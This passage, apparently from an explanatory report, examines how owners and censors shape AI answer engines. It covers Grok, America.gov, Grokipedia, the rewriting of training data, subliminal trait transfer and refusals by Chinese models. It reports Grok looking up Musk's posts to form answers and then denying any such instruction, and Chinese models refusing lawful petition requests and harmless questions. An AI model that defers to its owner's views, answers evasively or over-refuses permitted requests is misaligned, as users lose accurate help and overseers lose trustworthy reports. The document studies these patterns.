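Trump Media could reasonably reply that an open search has a slant too. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* offers some evidence for this. The study needed a balanced set of articles for five questions about the 2026 US elections, and took them mainly from a collection of sources that real AI systems had retrieved. For three of the questions, the collection had too few right-leaning articles, so the author had to look for more elsewhere. The systems may have favoured left-leaning outlets, or right-leaning outlets may have published less on those questions or blocked the software that collects web pages.

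Open searches can also leave out important sources, apparently without anyone intending it. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines a service in Iceland that could answer either from chosen documents or from the web. In 287 answers based on web searches, it never cited RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The politics of the outlets it did cite roughly matched those of the population on one measure, nationalism versus internationalism. But the only two outlets with nationalist-leaning audiences were among those that experts flagged as problematic, so removing the flagged outlets would have made the sources less politically balanced.

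The mix of sources also varies between tests of the same product. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) finds that Perplexity cites almost no social media or forums, but it cited Reddit and YouTube when Axios tested it in August 2025. The two tests used different questions, and Perplexity may have changed its search since then.

A list of citations doesn't show how much each source contributed, either. An answer with ten links to Fox News may not have used all ten. *Answer Bubbles* scores how evenly answers cover the sources they cite, where 0 is perfectly even. Perplexity scored 0.178, almost the same as the summaries in Google's search results (0.177) and slightly less even than OpenAI's search tool (0.164).

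### Official sources that contradict the government

America.gov uses a narrower list of sources than an open search, and a very different one from Truth Social's. Financial Express' *What is America.gov?* (2026) reports that its answers come exclusively from federal, state and local government websites. Trump's officials control only some of the federal sites, because Congress and the courts have their own, and none of the state and local ones.

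Many of the launch-day contradictions came from ordinary records. TheWrap's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that America.gov cited the National Archives for the 2020 result. Cameron found that the site's answer on the cost of Trump's 2025 budget law relied largely on the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates budgets for Congress. Trump has called global warming a hoax, but the site answered that "federal climate-science pages" attribute most recent warming to human emissions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

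America.gov used Trump's wording where government sources had adopted it. It called the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America", with the former name in brackets. But it described the Pentagon as the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War. Many government pages presumably still use the old name, so the answer may depend on which pages the search finds. An owner who wants consistent answers from his own documents has to update all of them.

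An official document may also settle a narrower question than the one people are arguing about. Leeman (2026), in *Trump's AI Chatbot No Longer Refuting All His Wild Claims*, quotes America.gov's answer that US importers pay the tariff to the government and that foreign companies don't send the money to US Customs. This correctly describes how customs payments work, but the White House claims that foreigners will "ultimately bear the cost", for example by lowering their prices, and someone could accept both statements. Truth Search AI's answer in November went further by attributing most of the cost to American businesses and consumers.

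### When the documents and the model disagree

Truth Search AI and Perplexity's public site may have given Axios similar answers because their different sources reported the same facts. Or the model may have answered largely from what it learned in training, and the search results made little difference. The more likely explanation depends on how models respond when a retrieved passage contradicts what they learned.

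*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes how Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in documents with wrong ones and found that models mostly stuck to the answer they had memorised. Later researchers attributed this result to the crude replacements, and found that leading models readily accepted contradicting text when it was coherent and convincing.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how readily language models adopt wrong answers from documents they are given. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and supplied documents in which they had altered the answer. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had been less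 confident in their original answer.

This suggests that an owner could get a model to repeat false but plausible figures by putting them in its sources, and that getting it to repeat "Trump won the 2020 election" would be much harder. The models tested are now old, but the newer *Memory vs. Context?* also found that models' knowledge of famous subjects was the hardest to override.

Uncertainty doesn't always make a model more likely to accept what a new document says, however. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes DynamicQA, a set of questions about facts that stay the same, facts that change over time and facts that depend on one's viewpoint. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports that a new document was less likely to change a model's answer when the training text had left the model with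 conflicting answers. This seems to conflict with *ClashEval*. A possible explanation is that a model can be uncertain because its training text contained very little about a subject or because it contained a great deal that disagreed, and one more document matters far more in the first case. Models have been trained on a great deal of text about who bears the cost of tariffs.

The wording of search results may also matter. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's agreement with a passage depends partly on how certain the passage sounds. The paper tests 19 ways of expressing a belief while keeping the claim the same. News reports tend to attribute a politician's claims ("Trump said") but state official figures as fact, so even friendly coverage might make a model more likely to accept the figures.

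### How much a model should trust its sources

A developer can't avoid this problem by always trusting the documents or always trusting the model. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives the example of two answers that faithfully repeated what the search had found, which was a forum joke in one case and a satirical article in the other. Models' own knowledge is reliable for well-known subjects but poor for obscure ones. The paper treats the choice as a matter of probability. Let π be how often the documents are right in a particular product. Then, when document and model disagree and one of them is right,

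log(odds that the document is right) = log(π / (1 − π)) + log(evidence ratio)

The evidence ratio measures how strongly the other evidence favours the document over the model. Suppose the documents are right 80% of the time, which gives them odds of 4 to 1. If the question is about last month's prices and the other evidence favours the document 2 to 1, the odds become 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the document is right. If a document claims that Trump won in 2020 and the other evidence favours the model 100 to 1, the odds become 4 to 100, or about 4%.

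The proposed method lets the developer set π. An owner could raise it to make the model follow his chosen sources, but even at 99% the claim about 2020 would reach only about a 50% probability. Raising it would also make the model more likely to accept a Fox News report of a poll that favoured Obama.

Existing systems don't necessarily make any such calculation. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes compliance, where the model follows the passage even though it had learned something else, from resolution, where the system detects the conflict and selects one of the two claims. Standard retrieval can easily end in compliance, because the model writes its answer directly from the passages.

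The passages often disagree with each other too. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a 2026 finding by Yuan and colleagues that 57% of web queries bring back contradicting paragraphs. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a lower rate of 25% from Liu and colleagues (2025) for general-knowledge questions, even unambiguous ones. It also cites evidence that leading models often overlook such conflicts and give overconfident answers. In November, Truth Search AI began several answers with a flat "Yes" or "No", though some of its sources may well have disagreed.

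To find out whether Truth Search AI's answers came from the passages or from the model, a tester could ask the same questions with no search, with a search limited to Trump Media's list, and with an open search. If the answers without a search already contradicted Trump, changing the websites wouldn't have helped him much. A tester could also use the more precise design in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, which gives each model the same ten search results per question, including one that advances a false claim or conspiracy theory. Differences between the models' answers then can't come from differences in the search results. Another test could keep the same model and change the results, for instance by replacing Fox's news reports with its opinion columns.

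### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Retrieval can also lead an engine to agree with its owner. Soon after Grok 4 was released in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. They could see the searches in the steps the model writes out before it answers.

AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" Grok 4 looked up Musk's latest posts about Mars on X, then gave his view as its main answer. When the researcher Jeremy Howard asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, Grok also reviewed Musk's posts. For the New York mayoral election, it consulted polls first, then found that Musk's recent posts didn't mention the race. It still assessed the candidates, noting that Zohran Mamdani's proposed $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

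Grok didn't mention Musk in its answers to most of AFP's questions. When AFP asked whether it had instructions to consult him, Grok denied that this was a "default or mandated step". xAI said on X on 15 July that, when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. If so, the denial was accurate, because nobody had told Grok to agree with its owner, but it could identify its owner and used his posts in place of an opinion of its own. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this.

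Musk's influence entered at the first of the five steps, when the model chose what to search for. Trump Media apparently picked whole news outlets and got their polls and price figures along with their opinions. A search for one man's posts returns little except his opinions, so an answer based on them nearly always agrees with him. An owner could set this up deliberately at almost no cost. But users can see it if the product shows its searches, and the model has little information to use when the owner hasn't commented.

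### The November 2026 reply

Sixteen months later, posts on X embarrassed Musk instead. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on the night of 8 November 2026, Musk replied to a meme about "white guilt" from an account called VladTheInflator. Landymore describes the meme as playing down the Atlantic slave trade. Musk tagged Grok and asked whether the meme's claims were true, and Grok rated them "mostly accurate".

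Another user then asked Grok whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and quoted the account's posts, including one saying that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment" and another saying that Nazis were "sounding better by the day". In a follow-up, Grok added that Musk had replied to the account and reposted it several times before.

Musk probably didn't want this answer, and its sources were on a website he owns. It didn't strictly contradict him, though, because he hadn't publicly claimed that the account belonged to anyone else. The question was very easy to answer by retrieval because it concerned what one account had written, and the posts were available to quote. Deciding whether the account's owner is a Nazi requires a further, small inference from those posts.

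Grok's verdict on the meme is harder to defend. Checking claims about the history of slavery meant choosing among many sources and judging whether individually accurate statements could still mislead. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. Musk's question invited Grok to confirm the meme, the other user's invited it to confirm the accusation, and both got the answer they seemed to want.

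## What happens when a model rewrites its own source material

An owner who dislikes what a model learned in training can also try to replace the text it learned from. Musk announced on 20 June 2025 that Grok 3.5 ("maybe we should call it 4") would rewrite all human knowledge, according to Ngo's *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* quotes him as promising to do this by "adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain Grok on the rewritten text. Musk also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

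The post describes an intention, although Ngo's headline presents the work as already under way. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, 19 days later, but Musk planned to use that model for the rewriting, so its release doesn't show whether any rewriting took place. xAI's summary for Grok 4.6 mentions "internally generated data", which is too vague to establish that xAI has trained a model on rewritten text, let alone on a rewrite of everything.

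### Once around the loop

The plan would work roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses the documents and writes instructions for the rewriting.
2. The first model compares each passage with what it learned in training, or with pages it looks up, and changes whatever doesn't fit. Its leanings enter here, because they affect which statements it treats as errors.
3. It adds information that seems to be missing. Any detail it invents now sits in the text beside the facts from the source.
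4. It writes out the new version. Caveats and minority views can drop out, and so can attributions, which turns a politician's claim into a statement of fact.
5. A filter rejects bad rewrites. If the same model does the filtering, it will probably approve many of its own mistakes.
6. The developer trains the second model on the new text.

The second step is the problem for Musk, because he wanted the same model he had accused of parroting the media to correct the record. In the earlier example, 1,000,000 passages support claim A and 50,000 support the owner's claim B. If the model treats B as an error and changes 80% of the passages containing it, B's share falls from 4.8% to about 1%.

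To get the opposite result, the owner first has to bias the rewriter towards B with instructions or fine-tuning, which may be what the divisive facts were for. Such a rewriter would be very effective, because each changed passage removes one A and adds one B. Making the two claims equally common would take 475,000 changed passages, half the number of new passages otherwise needed. Raising B to 90% would take 895,000 changed passages, a tenth of the number of new passages otherwise needed to reach that share.

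Using one model to rewrite everything also changes the kind of errors in the text, because a single model tends to repeat its own mistakes, while thousands of human authors make different ones. Krestnikov's small models favoured correct solutions over random errors but not over consistent ones, so a new model may learn the rewriter's repeated mistakes most readily.

Omissions are the hardest errors to repair. If each rewrite drops a particular caveat 20% of the time, about a third of the copies still have it after five rounds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Once the last copy is gone, no later model can learn the caveat from the corpus. A developer can avoid this by keeping the originals in the training data, but that also keeps the text Musk called garbage.

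### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model's leanings can even reach a second model through text that doesn't express them. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. A "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model.

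Gisler and colleagues' own experiment is closer to Musk's plan because the teacher model rewrote sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects as faithfully as possible. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. When the teacher had been told to love dolphins, a student model trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

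The dolphin effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the sentences attacked dolphins, for example by calling them "vicious bullies". Someone checking the paraphrases for pro-dolphin statements would have found almost none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrases also transferred a preference for tigers in a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric reason why this can happen. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where θ₀ is the starting model, Δ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its preference, and ε is the size of that change. The student also starts at θ₀, and training on the teacher's text moves it by δ. Its squared distance from the teacher then changes by

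‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

This is negative if δ is small and points even partly in the direction Δ, so the student gets closer to the teacher. Suppose a model has only two weights, with the starting model at (0, 0) and the teacher at (1, 0). If training on number sequences moves the student to (0.3, 0.4), its squared distance from the teacher falls from 1 to 0.65, even though the student moved further along the second weight than the first.

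The argument depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. The same change to the weights could have a quite different effect in a model that started from different ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that a shared start is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't strictly necessary but makes a very large difference. They trained small students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

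| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

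The first four rows are for Pythia models. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, teacher-student pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage, but a rewritten corpus contains only text.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, not far above the original 9%. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

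Under Musk's plan, subliminal learning would probably be weak if xAI started again from random weights, but could be considerable if it continued training an existing Grok. In both cases, the visible changes to the text would very likely matter more, because the rewriter would be told to alter the content. If ChatGPT's answers contributed to Grok's early slant, as Babuschkin suggested, they probably did so through what they said, because ChatGPT and Grok presumably don't share a starting model.

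### Going around again

Musk described one round of rewriting, but a developer could repeat it, and model-written text also enters later training collections through the web. Repeated training on a model's own output can cause model collapse, in which rare content gradually disappears. If each document a model writes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a certain fact, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 new documents contains it. A model that rewrites existing text should lose less, because it works from the original passage. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) also cites studies which found that keeping enough human text in the mix prevents or limits collapse.

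In their own experiment, they tested whether biases grow when a model is repeatedly trained on its own writing. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. Among other things, they measured the gap between how well the model recognises men's and women's professions. When each new biography began with the opening words of a real one, the gap grew from 13.2 after training on the human text to 19.4 after five rounds. When the model wrote from three examples instead, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5.

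Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. This was true in the first round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By the third round the score had fallen from 42% to 36% with one method and 29% with the other, a drop that a developer would surely notice.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as superstition, flattery or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the trait. When the training text was free-form documents, which most resemble pre-training text, the trait was amplified in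 12 of 270 trials and persisted or faded in the rest. When a trait was amplified, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably only with preference tuning, when each round continued from the previous model and rewarded the newest model's answers over the original's. When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly stopped growing.

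The two studies are hard to reconcile, because Proskurina and colleagues also found that bias grew when they restarted from the same model each time. The kind of trait may matter, since a lot of existing text already links nursing with women, whereas Roe and colleagues added their traits with a limited number of examples. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which political bias did grow over repeated training of GPT-2, a much older model. The evidence suggests that a rewriter's slant would probably carry over to the next model, but not that it would necessarily grow each time.

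### Grokipedia

Grokipedia lets outsiders compare a text with Grok's rewrite of it. xAI launched the encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with 885,279 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of them within three days. About 56% of the articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia, and these are very close to the originals. The others differ more from their Wikipedia counterparts, especially on politicians and controversial subjects.

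Some errors survived the rewriting. Wikipedia's article on an Indian power station contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and Grokipedia's did too.

The sources changed more than much of the text. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, and relies less on news sites and more on academic, government and user-written pages. Sources that Wikipedia's editors class as generally unreliable make up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. At least one blacklisted source appears in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's list naturally favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for the commercial arm of Wikipedia's parent organisation, but independent ratings of websites showed a similar pattern.

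About 1,050 citations lead to conversations with Grok itself. In one small example of the loop, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok described its findings as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia's article on him then cited the conversation as a source, but the sentence that relied on it left out the warning about speculation.

### How the biographies moved

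The most detailed political comparison is Koch and Posztos's *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). They compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026, and of 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections.

Researchers split each biography into sentences and used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. The biography's lean is the average difference between the two probabilities across its sentences. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raises the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1.

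In February, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and the average shift for the group was 0.126. Of the 590 Democratic biographies, 53% leaned further right, but the average shift was only 0.001. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, including those of non-politicians, the average shift was 0.002. In November, the average shifts for the same Republicans and Democrats were 0.125 and 0.000, although xAI had apparently rewritten part of the encyclopedia in March.

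This looks like simple favouritism until one considers how conservative each politician is. For 1,022 of them, Koch and Posztos had a score based on votes in Congress, with liberals below zero and conservatives above. Lean rises with this score by 0.210 per unit on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, or 2.08 times as steeply. The difference between the two encyclopedias is about

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

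A politician at +0.5 therefore moves right by 0.18, and one at −0.5 moves left by 0.05. The shift changes direction at about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move right and very liberal ones move left. These movements cancel out in the Democratic average.

The slope is also about twice Wikipedia's within each party. Simply favouring Republicans wouldn't produce this, because it would move all their biographies right by about the same amount, however conservative they were. An owner hostile to the left would also have little reason to want the most liberal Democrats' biographies to sound as if a liberal had written them. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Tam's Llama base model did something similar when it described the Heritage Foundation in the think tank's own words.

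They also tested directly whether Grokipedia favors Musk's interests. His political committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in races involving 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 isn't statistically significant, and Grokipedia didn't edit the articles of the Republicans in Musk's races more often during the campaign. With so few politicians, the test can only rule out an extra shift of more than about 0.07, which is half the shift other Republicans get. It also didn't measure how Grokipedia treats Musk's companies or his critics.

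Koch and Posztos describe three limits of their study. The classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's positions, so an article with more about those positions could score as more partisan even if its tone were neutral. The slope was still about double among the pairs of articles closest in length, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect. Politicians who never served in Congress have no voting score, which leaves out 592 of the 1,614. The study also can't show whether other language models would write the biographies the same way.

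### A stretch and a tilt

Other audits find that Grokipedia tilts to the right. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek models rate articles on 1,394 government members from around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to economically right-wing politicians and less favourable to supporters of gay rights, whom Wikipedia's articles slightly favoured. Even Grok rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin of the four models. Nobody has checked these ratings against human ones.

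Vlahos and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies. One looked at six pairs of articles and found that both encyclopedias mostly lean left but that Grokipedia is modestly further right. The other examined 395 introductions and found more flattering language on Grokipedia in articles about US politics.

A rightward tilt is compatible with Koch and Posztos's results, because their formula includes both a stretch (the 0.227) and a general shift to the right (the 0.067). An audit that averages over politicians will pick up the shift, while one limited to very liberal Democrats could find movement to the left. Vlahos and colleagues' results also show a stretch, since politicians' ideology explains 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's.

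The findings on social liberals are harder to reconcile. Vlahos and colleagues find Grokipedia harsher on them, while Koch and Posztos find that the most liberal politicians' biographies sound more liberal. The two studies use different samples and measure different things, and an article can dwell on someone's left-wing positions and still be unflattering. At launch, Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". A classifier could label such a passage liberal because of her words, while a judge could rate it hostile because it appears in the introduction.

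Articles in Vlahos and colleagues' sample also shrank between versions, from about 15,500 words at launch to 6,500, so the early findings on sources may no longer hold.

Grokipedia's slant could spread beyond its readers. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count that Koch and Posztos quote, and other developers may train on its articles. To find out how much of the slant is specific to xAI, someone could have several companies' models rewrite the same Wikipedia biographies. If they all stretched the spectrum by about the same amount, the stretch would come from using a language model as the author, and Musk's influence could at most explain the tilt.

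## How far refusals and filters can enforce an owner's line

An owner who can't make an answer engine agree with him may settle for using refusals and filters to stop it from disagreeing. For example, if he claims that Trump won the 2020 election and a user asks who won, the engine can neither support nor deny his claim by answering "I can't discuss elections" instead of "Biden won".

Refusals are easier to produce than false assertions because they don't have to fit with the model's other answers, and the same refusal can be used for any question.

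In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compared training a model to recite an official position with training it to refuse, using a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They added ten examples about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, then asked the trained model 200 new questions about Taiwan. When the ten answers recited Beijing's position, the model censored 82% of its new answers, either by reciting that position or by refusing. When all ten were the same refusal sentence, it censored 98.5%. Using thirty recitals instead of ten raised the rate to 95.5%, closing most of the gap. The model's mathematics and science scores hardly fell, but it also began censoring sensitive Chinese subjects that the examples hadn't covered.

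### Ways to block an answer

A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse certain questions. Because the model generalises from the examples, it can recognise a forbidden question in unfamiliar wording, but it may also refuse harmless questions that resemble the forbidden ones. The owner can't correct those refusals without more training.

A fixed reply is a stock text that the system gives whenever a certain subject comes up, so the owner can approve every word in advance. But users who compare their answers will see that they all got the same text, as happened with America.gov's line about political commentary.

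The simplest filters look for keywords, and the owner can add a new one in minutes. They have the same weakness as word-for-word searches of training text. A filter that blocks "Tiananmen" rejects a tourist's question about opening hours but misses a question about what the army did in Beijing in June 1989. A classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, handles paraphrases better, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

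A filter on the draft answer catches forbidden content however the user worded the question. The service must either hold back each answer until the check finishes or remove text the user has already started reading. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that some services shut down and delete whole conversations.

Harmless questions can be blocked for reasons that are hard to foresee. When Pan and Xu asked the Chinese model DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect it did so because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

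### Rules and tests in China

China is the best test of how far blocking can go. The state doesn't own most of the country's answer engines, but it sets rules for what they may generate, and developers have to comply before launch.

The main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The regulator also checks companies after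 they register. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that several had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 gives the numbers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu among the organisations that drafted it. Its reference method for testing a service includes:

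- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week
- at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't, updated at least once a month
- a random sample of at least 300 questions from each set, where the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and at most 5% of the second
- a further test in which at least 90% of the generated content is free of 31 listed risks, one of which is harming the national image

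Services also have to screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering forbidden material. CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter rules, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The questions that a model shouldn't refuse include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't meet the standard by having the model refuse every political question. The model has to answer these questions without harming the national image. The people who label training examples help with both the refusals and the answers. In its note on a draft of the companion standard for labeling, CSET explains that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

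Even a model that passes could block many legitimate questions. Suppose a service receives 100,000 questions a day about Chinese politics and history, of which 1,000 are forbidden. A model that only just meets both limits would refuse 950 of the forbidden questions and 4,950 of the others, so about five in six refusals would be mistakes. A stricter limit on false blocks would reduce these mistakes, but the model would then probably answer more of the forbidden questions.

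### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, before the rules took effect, so nobody could have chosen them to suit how later models behaved.

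They also counted answers that lacked the key facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these answers questioned the premise or left out the sensitive part. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That error may come from a gap in the training text rather than an attempt to mislead, because Chinese censors have removed so much about him from the web.

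In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. The service returned an error or nothing for 12 topics. For another 72, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with the 20 control topics. Counting keywords is a crude measure, since an answer can repeat every keyword and still be false.

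Naseh and colleagues counted both refusals and answers that recited official positions as censorship. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every answer on 66 of those subjects. By contrast, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a broader range of subjects and found very few from DeepSeek.

| Study | Questions put to DeepSeek | What counted | Rate |
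|---|---|---|---|
| *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* | Social issues, July–September 2025 | Refusals | 2.5% in English, 2.7% in Chinese |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646 topics censored in China | Blocks and off-topic answers | 13% |
| Pan and Xu | 145 questions on Chinese politics | Refusals | About 36% |
| Naseh and colleagues | 2,880 questions on 96 sensitive subjects | Refusals and official-line answers | Over 90% on 86 of the 96 subjects |

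The rates differ mainly because the questions and definitions differ, though differences between DeepSeek versions may also contribute. A model can also censor heavily while rarely refusing. In a larger set of 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues selected because R1 censored them, only 2.7% of the answers were refusals. The rest gave the official line, usually without any reasoning first.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in an invented one. Kimi offered a practical plan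 for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it was hostile to the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 41.7% of requests that merely criticised it. This resembles censorship on Chinese social media, which earlier research found to be harsher on collective action than on criticism. Still, 41.7% is a high refusal rate for requests that involve no organising. When asked to classify such criticism, three of the four models correctly labelled it as not mobilising anyone 95.2% of the time, so a failure to classify it doesn't explain the false blocks. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because a forbidden answer harms them more than an unnecessary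 refusal, but they couldn't test this.

### The same model in another language

Non-answers take different forms in Chinese and English. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 23% of the Chinese-language answers deflected, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would miss these deflections. The gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries was also smaller in Chinese, at about 20 percentage points, than in English, at about 62.

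Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% because they had selected only questions that R1 censored in English, so the figures don't show that R1 is strictest in English. The training does carry over to other languages, but unevenly, and an owner who tested only the main language could miss the gaps.

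Russian models seem to refuse mostly in Russian. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates when GigaChat and YandexGPT were asked about political figures in Russian. The paper warns that some apparent refusals only mean that the model lacked information about the person.

### Hosted services and downloaded models

A company that hosts a model can put filters around it, but those filters don't come with the downloaded weights. In four of the blocks that Qiu and colleagues recorded, DeepSeek's own service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found a higher overall refusal rate in the public interface of Google's Gemini, which it attributes to extra safety filters.

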